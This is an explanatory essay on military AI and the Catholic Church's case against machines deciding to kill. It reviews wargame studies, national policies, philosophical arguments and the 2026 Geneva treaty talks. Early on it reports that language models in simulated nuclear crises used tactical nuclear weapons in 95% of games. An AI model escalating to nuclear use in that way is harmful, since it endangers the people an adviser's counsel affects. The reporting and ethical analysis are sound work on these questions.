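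*Human vs. Machine* (Max Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) compared AI models with 214 national security experts in a fictional confrontation between the United States and China. The models and experts agreed on many choices but differed on particular actions, and telling the models to play people with extreme pacifist views barely changed the models' behavior. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London set three newer models against each other in 21 simulated nuclear crises. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games.

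These games don't predict how an army would use a model. The models had only the researchers' text as information, no lives were at stake, and fiction about nuclear crises in their training data may have influenced them. The designers decided which actions were available. The models from 2024 are now very old, and even Payne's have newer versions. No government is known to let a language model order a strike, so for now the studies are relevant to models used as advisers. An officer who relies on a ranked list might also rely on a model's fluent advice.

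### What governments require

The United States does not require a person to approve every attack. Under the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, rewritten in January 2023, commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That can mean deciding when and where to release a weapon that then finds its own target. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but weapons that only attack targets an operator has selected are exempt, as are many automatic defences. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered an "AI-first" strategy and told officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts. The Pentagon's dispute with the company Anthropic is over that demand.

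China says that humans should control weapons, and in 2018 it supported a ban on using fully autonomous ones. But in 2022 it gave a very narrow definition of the systems it considers unacceptable. They must be lethal, act without any human intervention throughout, be impossible to stop, kill indiscriminately, and learn beyond what people expect of them. A drone with an off switch would fall outside that definition. In November 2024 President Xi Jinping and President Joe Biden agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Their agreement is clearer than either country's policy on conventional arms, though it was a political statement, not a treaty.

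Russia also accepts human control in principle. But it argues that existing law is sufficient and that each state should decide what form that control takes, so its position rules out very little.

NATO adopted principles for military AI in 2021 and kept them when it revised its strategy in 2024. The principles include human responsibility and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways, but they set no minimum time for a person to review a target. In 2025 the alliance bought a version of the Maven Smart System for its own command.

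### How far the pope's claim holds

The claim is literally true of missile defence, where crews handed the decision to fire to machines decades ago because they had no time to make it themselves. The usual target is a missile, so few people would call this a decision about life and death unless something goes wrong.

The claim is strongest for decision-support systems, if finding, identifying and ranking people count as part of the decision. They should, because a person can sincerely approve a target without catching a mistake made at those steps, as seems to have happened at Minab. Someone who counts only the final order could still say that people decide, but the number of decisions has grown so much faster than the time to make them that each involves less scrutiny than it used to. How much less is uncertain, since neither the American nor the Israeli military publishes how long its officers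 spend on a target or how often they reject one.

Public evidence does not yet show that armies regularly let weapons choose which people to kill, but it does show them moving in that direction. A drone that can keep tracking a tank its pilot selected already carries a camera, a processor and software that recognises vehicles, so it needs little new hardware to look for tanks by itself.

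## Why does the Church say a machine may not decide to kill, and does the argument hold?

The Church says a machine may not decide to kill because the decision needs a moral judgement, which only a person can make and answer for. Vatican diplomats and popes have given four reasons since 2013. Together they make a good case for keeping people in charge of today's weapons. A permanent ban on machines deciding to kill is harder to defend, because it would still apply if machines one day killed fewer innocent people than soldiers do.

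### How the teaching developed

Archbishop Silvano Tomasi, then the Holy See's representative at the United Nations in Geneva, spoke mostly about remotely piloted drones in his *Holy See Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons and Drones* of November 2013. He said their operators need training, information and enough time to make sound ethical decisions. He was even more wary of automation, because a pre-programmed system only follows its instructions and has no inborn sense of right and wrong.

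Tomasi's speech at the first governmental expert meeting on autonomous weapons, in May 2014, already contains most of what the Church says today. Vatican Radio's *Archbishop Tomasi* (2014) prints it in full. He asked whether machines that comply with the laws of war could truly replace humans in decisions over life and death, and said, "The answer is no." A year later, according to Vatican Radio (2015), he said it would be wise to prohibit lethal robots that humans cannot effectively control. In 2021 the Holy See's ambassador in Geneva said that the human capacity for moral judgement cannot be "replaced by, or programmed into, a machine", according to National Catholic Register's *Vatican Again Calls for a Moratorium on Killer Robots*.

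Pope Francis gave the diplomats' position papal authority. In *Artificial Intelligence and Peace*, his message for the World Day of Peace 2024, Francis (2023) wrote that autonomous weapon systems "can never be morally responsible subjects". In his June 2024 speech to G7 leaders, *Participation of the Holy Father Francis in the G7 at Borgo Egnazia*, Francis (2024) distinguished choosing from deciding. He said that a machine makes a technical choice among several possibilities by applying fixed criteria or statistics. Human beings also choose, but they can decide "in their hearts", which takes practical wisdom. He asked the leaders to ban lethal autonomous weapons and added that no machine should ever "choose" to take a human life, which rules out even the technical choice when the result is a death.

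In January 2025 the Vatican's dicasteries for doctrine and culture published *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on artificial and human intelligence that Francis had approved. It repeats his call for a ban (paragraph 100) and warns of an arms race (paragraph 99). It also takes up the fear of some AI researchers that machines able to kill with precision are a small step from machines capable of destruction on a huge scale (paragraph 101), but says that malicious people are the more immediate danger (paragraph 102). It then asks for the highest levels of ethical scrutiny for AI in armaments (paragraph 103), which stops short of rejecting all military AI.

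In his peace message for 2026, Leo XIV called the delegation of life-and-death decisions to machines an "unprecedented and destructive betrayal" of the humanist principles that protect every civilization. Five months later he put the prohibition into an encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*. "Moral judgment cannot be reduced to calculation," he writes in paragraph 198, because it involves conscience, personal responsibility and recognition of the other as a person. He concludes that nobody may entrust lethal decisions to artificial systems. In paragraph 197 he gives another reason, that autonomous weapons make war easier to start.

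In paragraph 198 Leo still favours instilling values and boundaries in AI systems, which is consistent with the prohibition. A targeting program that won't mark a hospital as a target is better than one that will, and Leo can welcome that limit while denying that it makes the program fit to decide who dies. He also writes there that "no algorithm can make war morally acceptable". The Vatican's *World Day of Peace 2027* repeats this line in announcing the theme of his next peace message, "Disarming Technology, Serving Peace".

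### Conscience and calculation

The argument from conscience has three premises:

1. Nobody may kill a person unless someone has judged that this killing is morally right.
2. Moral judgement needs a conscience, and calculation cannot replace it.
3. Machines only calculate.

It follows that nobody may leave the judgement to a machine. The reasoning behind the second and third premises is in paragraph 39 of the Vatican note, which says that only a human being makes decisions freely, accepts their consequences and can listen to the voice of conscience.

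Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, would accept that his machines have no conscience. In a footnote to an essay on lethal autonomy, he says he does not use "autonomy" in the philosopher's sense, which involves free will. He thinks a weapon only has to obey the rules. With funding from the US Army, he designed an "ethical governor", software that checks each proposed attack against the laws of war and the mission's orders, and blocks the attack if it breaks any of them.

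Arkin argues in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* that autonomous weapons could eventually behave more ethically than human soldiers, and that even imperfect ones could reduce civilian deaths. IEEE Spectrum's *Autonomous Robotic Weapons Could Reduce Civilian Casualties* lists some of his reasons. A robot can take risks on behalf of civilians, so it can hold its fire when a frightened soldier would shoot. Engineers can build it without anger. It can combine information from more sources faster than a soldier can, and it could report abuses by the soldiers it works with. As evidence that soldiers fall short, he cites a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in 2006, in which only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that civilians should be treated with dignity and respect.

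Tomasi considered Arkin's idea in 2014. According to Vatican Radio, he said that programming an "ethical governor" to apply the law, "even if possible, is not sufficient", because decisions over life and death require compassion and insight.

George Orwell wrote that, while fighting in the Spanish Civil War, he once held his fire when an enemy soldier ran past half-dressed, holding up his trousers. The man was visibly a fellow creature, and Orwell no longer felt like shooting him. The laws of war allowed the shot, so a governor would not have blocked it. A governor checks only whether a killing is permitted, whereas a person can also ask whether it is necessary, or be unable to go through with it. A programmer could add a rule for a case like Orwell's, but would have to anticipate it first.

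*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) defends this part of the Church's view without theology. Wood and Rebera argue that good judgement consists of seeing what matters in a situation, an ability nobody can write down as a set of rules. A system might correctly identify an enemy fighter and still miss the reasons for not attacking him.

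But conscience also leaves people free to do terrible things. At My Lai in 1968, American soldiers murdered hundreds of Vietnamese villagers. A machine with a working governor would not have fired. Hugh Thompson, an American helicopter pilot, landed between the soldiers and some of the villagers and told his crew to cover him. In an army of machines without a governor, no one would have intervened as he did. Arkin is right about the massacre and the Church is right about Thompson, but the case does not show which kind of conduct is more common in war.

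The third premise also may not stay true. In paragraph 32 of the Vatican note, the dicasteries say that AI "cannot currently replicate moral discernment", which sounds like a claim about present technology. But in a footnote they extend the claim to future systems, writing that even one that seemed truly intelligent "would still remain functional in nature". Human Rights Watch (2025) makes a secular version of the case and also mixes two kinds of claim. It says that autonomous weapons would not be sentient and so could not feel compassion, and that they could not interpret complex, rapidly changing situations. The second claim is about engineering, and it becomes riskier to rely on as the software improves.

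Wood and Rebera reach a different conclusion from the Church. They think that a commander with good character, practised judgement and enough knowledge of the system can responsibly use an autonomous weapon whose inner workings nobody fully understands. *Warfare* (2026) describes weapons that may act independently in "kill–no–kill decisions", but Wood and Rebera say that machines decide nothing and merely "execute processes".

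If they are right, the Church is forbidding something that cannot happen. It could accept their point, which is close to Francis's own distinction, and object instead that when an autonomous weapon kills someone, nobody has decided that this person should die, because the commander only decided to release the weapon.

The strength of the argument from conscience then depends largely on how much the commander knew when releasing the weapon. Suppose an officer has watched a valley, seen only a column of tanks, and releases a weapon there for ten minutes. The officer has judged the attack about as well as one who orders artillery fire. If the same officer releases the weapon over a town for a day, it may kill people who weren't there when the officer last looked. The argument is convincing against the second release, but much less so against the first.

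### Who answers for the dead?

The best-known version of the argument from responsibility was published by the philosopher Robert Sparrow in 2007. He starts from the principle that in a just war, someone must be answerable for each death. He then asks who is answerable when an autonomous weapon kills the wrong people. The programmers can reply that they warned of errors, or that the system learned its behaviour after it left them. The commander can reply that nobody could have predicted what it would do. Punishing the machine makes no sense. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) summarises his conclusion that if no human can justly take the blame and machines are not moral agents, using the weapon is unethical.

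Sparrow was applying an idea from Andreas Matthias, who in 2004 described a "responsibility gap" that arises when machines learn. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) quotes his definition, in which "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to assume responsibility for them.

Tomasi used the same argument in 2014, when he warned of an "accountability vacuum". The argument is hard to reconcile with what the Vatican has written since. According to paragraph 46 of *Antiqua et Nova*, people who use AI for a task and follow its results are "ultimately responsible for the power they have delegated". If that is always true, there is no vacuum. Leo's complaint about leaders who shirk responsibility also assumes that those leaders are responsible.

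Paragraph 44 may reconcile these statements. In it, the dicasteries say that complex systems make it difficult to determine who is responsible. So someone may be guilty, but a court or a bereaved family may be unable to find out who. This problem is serious but more ordinary than Sparrow's, because good records and honest investigations would reduce it.

Philosophers still disagree about whether the gap is real. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) describes "fatalists", who think nobody can close it, and "deflationists", who think existing institutions can cope with the remaining uncertainty. A deflationist would say that an officer who releases a weapon knowing it sometimes misidentifies people has accepted that risk, and is reckless if the risk is too high. *Collective Moral Responsibility, Institutionalisation and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)* (2025), from HCSS, a think tank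 in The Hague, approaches the question through the idea that people who act together can share responsibility for the outcome.

*Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, who split the responsibility gap into four. Roughly, people may be unable to say who deserves blame, who can explain the act to those it harmed, who has to account for it in public, or who had the duty to prevent it. An army could deal with the last three by naming an officer for each weapon release and publishing its inquiries. The gap in blame is harder to close, because everyone might have taken proper care and the weapon might still have killed a family.

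But the same is true of human crews. Soldiers who make a reasonable mistake about a target usually commit no crime. Human approval also does not guarantee that anyone will be held to account. People apparently approved the strike on the school in Minab, but the Pentagon has not published its inquiry.

The philosopher John Danaher has argued that responsibility gaps can sometimes be good, because they relieve people of tragic choices. This is almost the opposite of Leo's view. In his 2013 speech, Tomasi cited a study in which nearly 30% of drone pilots suffered "burnout", which the military describes as an existential crisis. Danaher might see this as a reason to spare the pilots. The Church would have to answer that killing ought to trouble someone, since a government that isn't troubled by it has one less reason to stop.

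*The Start Button Problem* finds that no proposed solution to the moral gap has enough agreement to count as settled. Even so, the argument supports a demand few people would reject: that an identifiable and informed person take responsibility for every release of such a weapon. It doesn't show that killing by machine is wrong when someone does take that responsibility.

### A person or a set of numbers

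According to the argument from dignity, anyone who kills a person, even an enemy soldier they may lawfully shoot, owes that person recognition as a human being. A machine cannot give this recognition, so the person it kills suffers a wrong in addition to death, even if the target was legitimate and the aim perfect.

*The Humanization of Robots and the Robotization of the Human Person*, from the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, quotes a statement of this view from a collection of the Holy See's speeches, which says that to a machine a person is "only a set of numbers", interchangeable with any other object to which it applies its rules. A post on a blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) finds the same concern in Leo's encyclical and calls a weapon that kills without a human decision the "purest expression" of reducing a person to a thing. In his message for 2024, Francis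 had similarly objected to civilian software that ranks people for mortgages or asylum, because it identifies a unique person with a set of data and leaves no room for mercy or for the chance that someone has changed.

Critics reply that older weapons don't recognise anyone either. A cruise missile cannot detect who is in the building, and a land mine kills whoever steps on it. The German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher has argued that it makes no difference to the victims' dignity whether the aircraft that threatens them has a crew.

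The missile is the easier case for the Church, because a person chose the building it hits. The Holy See readily condemns mines, and it joined the treaty banning anti-personnel mines in 1998. But campaigners won that treaty mainly by showing that mines maim farmers and children for decades after a war, which is a different objection from saying that a machine may not decide to kill.

Artillery is a harder case for the argument. A gun crew that shells a trench several kilometres away does not see the men in it or choose between them. The Church does not forbid artillery, so it must be enough that the officer in command knows there are people in the trench and takes their deaths seriously. An officer who releases an autonomous weapon over the same trench can also know this and take their deaths just as seriously.

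An autonomous weapon does differ from a shell in one way, because it compares each person with a profile and strikes those who match. Someone might reasonably find it worse to die because a program sorted them into a category than to die under general fire. This version of the argument separates the new weapons from missiles and mines, but it also condemns a good deal of killing that humans authorize. An officer who spends 20 seconds on a name from a computer's list, as one Israeli officer described, is also treating the person as data. The argument then distinguishes killing by category from killing after a real look at the person's situation, and humans and machines can each do either.

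*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) observes that debates about autonomous weapons often depend on arguments about dignity. Relying on these arguments may be a tactical mistake. Amanda Sharkey, a British computer scientist who opposes the weapons, reviewed the dignity arguments in 2019 and advised against relying on them alone. They express what many people find horrible about a machine that hunts human beings, but they don't easily explain why the same horror shouldn't extend to other ways of killing.

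### Does cheap force make war likelier?

Leo makes this argument in two sentences of paragraph 197, in the extract that CCJR reproduces. Tomasi had explained it more fully in 2014. If one side has "no casualties or tales of horror", its government risks less politically by going to war and has less reason to hesitate.

This argument, unlike the other three, leads to a prediction that researchers can test. James Igoe Walsh and Marcus Schulzke tested it for drones in the 2010s with survey experiments in the United States, and found more support for using force when it meant drone strikes rather than ground troops. The experiments measured public opinion in one democracy, and an autocrat may care less about public opinion. Russia, for example, has lost enormous numbers of soldiers in Ukraine and has kept fighting.

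Any technology that protects soldiers, including body armour, has the same effect. Writing about remotely piloted drones in 2010, the philosopher Bradley Strawser argued that commanders have a duty not to expose soldiers to avoidable risks. A government that sent infantry where a drone would do, just to keep war painful for itself, would be endangering its own troops to restrain its own decisions. Tomasi himself called it "understandable and legitimate" to reduce the danger to one's own forces. And if such technology makes force easier to use, it also makes it easier for a small country to resist an invasion.

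In the ICRC post, an African humanitarian points out that the capacity to build autonomous weapons is very unevenly distributed, which this exchange tends to overlook. If so, a state without such weapons could face an attacker who risks no soldiers, while its own people bear all the casualties. The restraint that Tomasi wanted to preserve would disappear first in wars between rich countries and poor ones.

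The argument is a good reason for governments to limit these weapons, but not a reason why a machine may not decide to kill. A drone flown from another country also keeps its pilot safe, and Tomasi made the same point about such drones in 2013. Autonomy mainly increases the number of drones, because an army that no longer needs a pilot for each one can launch many more.

### If the machine made fewer mistakes

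Suppose an autonomous system wrongly hits civilians in 2% of its strikes, while human crews do so in 5% of theirs. These figures are invented, and present weapons may not come close to them. Over 1,000 strikes, the crews would wrongly hit civilians 50 times and the machine 20 times, so using the machine would prevent 30 such strikes.

Modern Diplomacy's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2024) reports some scholars' view that autonomous weapons may in the long run distinguish civilians from fighters better than people can, and that using them might then become a moral obligation. It compares them to self-driving cars, which also have to make judgements that are difficult to program. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says that if the machines kill fewer innocents, restricting them, as Leo wants to do, becomes "ethically problematic".

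The comparison could mislead, because the crews may have been given the harder missions. An enemy will also look for ways to fool the machine, so an error rate measured in the first month may not last. A tired crew's mistake usually affects one strike, but a software fault can recur in every drone that runs the software until someone notices. The number of strikes matters too. At a 2% error rate, it takes 2,500 strikes to hit civilians wrongly 50 times. If the machine is so cheap and safe for the army that it launches more than two and a half times as many strikes as it did with crews, civilians end up worse off.

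| Reason for the prohibition | Does it survive the lower error rate? | What would decide the matter | Does it need religious premises? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines cannot tell civilians from fighters well enough | No | Error rates in real use | No |
| Only a conscience may decide to kill | Yes, if results are irrelevant to it | Whether releasing the weapon counts as the decision | Only to claim that no machine could ever have one |
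| Someone must answer for each death | Partly | Laws, records and inquiries | No |
| The victim deserves recognition as a person | Yes, in its strict form | How the manner of a death weighs against the number of deaths | Not for dignity itself, though perhaps for giving it that much weight |
| Cheap force makes war likelier | Only if attacks or wars increase enough | How governments behave once they have the weapons | No |

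Anyone who holds the strict form of the arguments from conscience or dignity has to accept the 30 extra strikes on civilians. Catholics traditionally reply that nobody may do evil so that good may come of it. Paragraph 41 of the Vatican note applies this principle to AI when it says that the means matter as well as the ends. Many secular philosophers also believe in absolute limits, for example on torture. But as in the case of Ukraine, the reply depends on delegating the decision to a machine being wrong in itself, which Arkin disputes.

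The rule against bombing civilians, a usual example of an absolute limit, protects the people who would otherwise die, but in this case the rule against letting machines decide would lead to civilian deaths. Most people in a town under attack would surely prefer the 2% error rate. The enemy soldiers might not, since a machine would never spare one of them for holding up his trousers. The Church would owe the townspeople an explanation, and Leo's paragraph is too short to include one.

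An army could combine crews and machines by having the machine propose targets and people review them. If the reviewers caught half of the machine's mistakes, civilians would be wrongly hit in about 1% of strikes, a lower rate than with either crews or machines alone. Reviewers who trust the machine too much may catch fewer, and the experiments on automation bias suggest they often would. An army could also put Arkin's governor on weapons that people fire, so that the software could block an unlawful shot but never order one. Nothing in the Church's teaching rules this out, and it suits Leo's wish for AI with values and boundaries built in. The conflict remains only where there is no time for review, as when a defender faces a swarm.

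The argument depends less on religion than one might expect. In paragraph 34 of the note, the dicasteries base human dignity on the belief that God created people in his own image. They add that this dignity underpins human rights and can be common ground with others. Human Rights Watch reaches much the same conclusion without mentioning God.

Faith matters more to the claim that no machine will ever be capable of moral judgement. The dicasteries base that claim on a view of the person as a unity of body and soul, and they explicitly reject the idea that a mind is the sum of its functions. Philosophers who accept that idea have no reason to rule out a machine with a conscience. Such a machine would not help Arkin's side of the argument much, though, because it might refuse to fight, and an army that forced it to fight would face a new moral problem.

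A person with no religious beliefs can support Leo's prohibition on more practical grounds for weapons that anyone could build soon. The case for letting machines decide to kill is that they would make fewer mistakes than people, but normally only the army that wants to use them has the data to test this. To make the case honestly, that army would have to publish how often its machines and its crews wrongly hit civilians under similar conditions, and no army is known to have done so.

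## Can treaties on AI weapons work without a change of heart?

Treaties on AI weapons can work between governments that distrust each other, as long as each side can check what the other is doing. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy thousands of missiles under mutual inspection, while still aiming nuclear weapons at each other. AI weapons are harder to check, because a drone that waits for a pilot's decision and one that doesn't may differ only in their software. Governments would have to rely more on trust, so John XXIII's demand for inner disarmament matters more for these weapons than it did for missiles. There is no treaty to test yet, and five days before Leo XIV's address of 26 November 2026, states meeting in Geneva failed to agree even to negotiate one.

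### Where the talks stand

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties, including the Holy See. The convention is a framework whose rules are in five protocols, on subjects such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons mostly want to add a sixth. A group of governmental experts, open to every party, has worked on the subject since 2017. The parties decide by consensus, so any country can block an agreement, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) explains.

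The experts' draft has two tiers. States would prohibit autonomous weapons that nobody can use lawfully, for instance because their effects are impossible to predict or limit. They would regulate the rest by restricting what kinds of target the weapons can attack, where they operate and for how long, and by requiring human judgement and control appropriate to the situation. A ship's missile defence would fall into the regulated tier. A drone that searches a battlefield for soldiers might fall into either, depending on how reliably it can recognise them and how tightly its commander restricts its use.

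On 5 September 2026, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, a first step towards possible treaty talks, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). A day earlier, Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that the United States and Russia might prevent any result. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, written for the newsletter of Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, Løvold (2026) calls the experts' report "heavily watered-down".

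No country has a veto in the United Nations General Assembly, and the supporters win easily there. In November 2025, 156 states voted in its disarmament committee for a resolution urging the experts to finish their draft with a view to negotiations. Five voted against, including Russia and the United States, though the United States had supported a similar resolution a year before. In 2026, 163 states voted in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. These resolutions don't bind anyone, but they show that the deadlock in Geneva comes from a few governments.

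In 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres set 2026 as his target for concluding negotiations on AI weapons. In a statement supporting him, the Holy See Mission quotes his call for talks "to conclude, by 2026", though news reports sometimes describe the date as a deadline for starting them. States have now missed both versions of the deadline.

### The review conference of November 2026

The convention's parties hold a review conference about every five years. In the joint statement that Silverman quotes, Guterres and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross had called the seventh, from 16 to 21 November, "the clearest path available" to treaty negotiations. But Deen (2026) reports in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* that Russia blocked the opening session over the European Union's right to speak, and the delegates spent the whole week in informal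 meetings.

Governments arrived with very different plans:

- Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on binding rules.
- The chair, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, proposed two years to negotiate a binding protocol. A dozen states wanted to finish in one.
- Britain, Germany and France proposed negotiations that left open whether the result would be binding.
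- The United States proposed five years of talks towards a non-binding agreement.

By the middle of the week, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed one, arguing that existing humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, is sufficient. The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026) reports the Red Cross's reply that this law doesn't sufficiently address the specific risks of autonomous weapons.

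The opponents are right that the law already forbids attacking civilians, whatever weapon an army uses, but it doesn't say how much a commander has to know about a target that a machine will choose an hour later. The opponents also have an interest in keeping the law vague. According to ABC News, Russia and the United States want "a freer hand" to develop such weapons.

According to Løvold, who followed the final night's drafting closely, delegates were considering negotiations on a "framework protocol" on Friday, a term that nobody seemed to understand. To win over Russia and the United States, the majority then dropped the presumption that the result would be a protocol and accepted "an instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. Under the draft at about two in the morning, states would still negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected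 to both that phrase and the word "negotiate". By half past three both had been removed, and states had agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028.

*Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces a statement in which the Swiss government called the outcome a significant step forward. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a significant achievement but conceded that one could see the glass as half empty. Campaigners were scathing, and Beatrice Fihn, who founded Lex International, said that states were "pushing the can down the road for two more years".

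The new mandate does go slightly further than the old one, which asked the experts only for elements of a possible instrument. But the Swiss had chaired the talks and had every reason to present the result favourably. Campaigners are right that the mandate commits nobody to a treaty and leaves each opponent with a veto in 2028. Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification policy at the International Atomic Energy Agency, told Deen that the states most committed to binding rules are increasingly prepared to pursue them elsewhere. They could follow Norway, which led the talks outside the UN that produced the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. Such a treaty would avoid the veto but bind only the states that chose to join.

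### What the Holy See asks for

As a party to the convention, the Holy See submitted its own paper to the review conference. Catholic Culture's *Holy See articulates position on lethal autonomous weapons systems* quotes the paper's main request, a moratorium on developing and using lethal autonomous weapons, with a specific ban on systems that choose people as targets and on any that "can be expected to cause accidental human casualties". InfoVaticana's *La Santa Sede pide en Ginebra prohibir las armas autónomas* (2026) explains that the moratorium would apply immediately, while states negotiate a binding instrument that bans the worst systems and regulates the others.

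At the previous review conference, in 2021, the Holy See's diplomat John Putzer expressed disappointment with the experts' results and asked for an international framework (Vatican News, *Holy See urges international agreement on killer robots*, 2021). In New York in May 2025, the Holy See Mission (2025) "strongly" supported a binding prohibition by 2026. In February 2026, the Holy See renewed its request for a moratorium at the Conference on Disarmament, another UN forum in Geneva (Crux, *Holy See renews call for moratorium on AI weapons development*, 2026).

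The diplomats could then cite *Magnifica Humanitas*. Human Rights Watch's *Vatican urges strict regulation of artificial intelligence in war* (2026) quotes Leo's demand that lethal force stay under "effective, self-aware and responsible human control". The title of one part of the November paper uses almost the same words.

The experts' draft would ban weapons that cannot be used lawfully, so a machine that targeted enemy soldiers accurately might be legal. The Holy See would ban that machine however accurate it was, because its targets are people. This position follows from the moral argument, which most defenders don't base on error rates.

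The second half of the ban is harder to defend as written. Almost any weapon in regular use can be expected to kill someone by accident eventually, including the air defences that protect Ukrainian cities. Humanitarian law sets a looser test, forbidding attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. If the Holy See means its wording literally, little would be left for the second tier to regulate. More likely it means weapons whose accidents are frequent or foreseeable in the place where an army uses them, and a treaty would have to specify this.

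The paper also gives a practical reason for acting soon, warning that "unforeseen interactions between algorithms of opposing factions" could lead to rapid and uncontrollable escalation. Trading programs in financial markets have similarly reacted to one another and driven prices down within minutes. An exchange can halt trading and cancel the worst transactions, but a missile strike cannot be undone. Governments therefore have a selfish reason to prevent such an accident, even without goodwill towards each other.

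### What exactly did John XXIII claim?

In paragraph 113 of *Pacem in Terris*, John XXIII says that nobody can stop the arms race unless disarmament reaches people's souls. Leo repeated this claim in November. Readers can take "unless" in at least three ways, and each implies a different prediction about treaties.

The strictest reading of Leo's call is that inner change must come first. If so, we would expect treaties between governments that still fear each other to fail, including any that diplomats now negotiate in Geneva. A milder reading is that inner change must accompany agreements, with negotiation and trust strengthening each other, as Paul VI thought. The mildest reading is that governments can make an agreement without trust, but it will last only if they come to trust each other.

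John can hardly have meant the first, since he asked for treaties and mutual inspection in the same passage. It is still worth testing, because both opponents of a treaty and people who would rather preach than negotiate could use it as an excuse.

Events contradicted this claim almost at once. In August 1963, four months after the encyclical and ten months after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. They could do this while still fearing one another because each could detect the others' tests from far away. But they went on testing underground and their arsenals kept growing, as John would have predicted about the arms race as a whole.

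A treaty on autonomous weapons might have the same limited success. Armies could comply with it and compete instead in decision-support systems, which the experts' two tiers would not cover as long as a person still formally decides.

### Missiles that inspectors could count

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987. It banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By mid-1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them. Inspectors watched missiles being destroyed, visited bases at short notice, and lived for years outside a missile factory in each country.

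Four years before the signing, Reagan had called the Soviet Union an evil empire, and Soviet negotiators had walked out of the missile talks. The two leaders designed the treaty for countries that distrusted each other, and Reagan liked to quote the Russian proverb "trust, but verify". The treaty is therefore strong evidence against the idea that trust must come first.

It counts less against the second reading. Gorbachev came to power in 1985 with a different view of security from his predecessors', and he made concessions they had refused, including inspections on Soviet soil. Reagan had come to believe that Soviet leaders truly feared an American attack. Both men had changed, though this was far from the conversion of whole peoples that John described. Inspections then gave each side evidence that the other was keeping its word.

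Inspections under the treaty ended in 2001, as the two governments had agreed. In 2014, the year Russia seized Crimea, the United States accused it of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied this and made accusations of its own. The United States withdrew in August 2019, partly because China, which had never joined, had built many such missiles. Russia then announced a moratorium on deploying such missiles, though NATO didn't believe it, and dropped the moratorium in August 2025.

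A supporter of John's third reading could say that the treaty lasted as long as the goodwill behind it. An arms-control specialist could reply that trouble came after the inspectors had left. Both goodwill and inspection had gone by the time the treaty collapsed, so the case can't show which loss mattered more. But Russia's moratorium is a warning for the Holy See's proposal, because a promise to hold back while diplomats talk is worth little if nobody can check that it is being kept.

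### A ban that nobody checked

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union, one of the three governments that kept the treaty's official documents, broke the ban from the start. It soon created a supposedly civilian organisation, Biopreparat, which helped to run a secret weapons programme with tens of thousands of staff. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992.

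Unverified treaties can fail partly because each side suspects the other of cheating. Ken Alibek, who had been deputy head of Biopreparat before he moved to the United States, later said that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. In fact, President Richard Nixon had ended the American offensive programme in 1969. If Alibek was typical, Soviet scientists built weapons to match a programme that no longer existed. Paragraph 113 describes this mechanism, in which governments arm because of what they imagine the other side is doing. Mutual inspections would have caught the Soviet violation, and might have removed one reason for it by showing Soviet inspectors that the American programme had ended.

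The ban on biological weapons has had some effect, since no government now admits to having them or argues that it should be allowed them. A treaty on autonomous weapons could achieve as much without inspections by making governments ashamed to say that their machines hunt people, though it might not stop them from building the machines.

States have also kept an unverified ban when few of them wanted the weapon. In 1995 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed by consensus to ban lasers designed to blind soldiers permanently. No army had yet used such lasers widely, and the ban has largely held. Armies had other ways to stop an enemy, so they didn't give up much. Armies that expect autonomous drones to win battles would give up more by accepting a ban.

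### The frightened neighbours of a state outside the treaty

The 1997 mine ban came from the kind of process Rauf describes. After a campaign turned public opinion against mines, Canada invited willing states to negotiate outside the UN forum, without Russia, China or the United States. Members have since destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. They report on themselves every year and independent researchers check the reports, but the treaty has no permanent inspectors. The treaty is the best evidence that a change of heart can lead to disarmament, because campaigners made a weapon that armies considered ordinary seem shameful.

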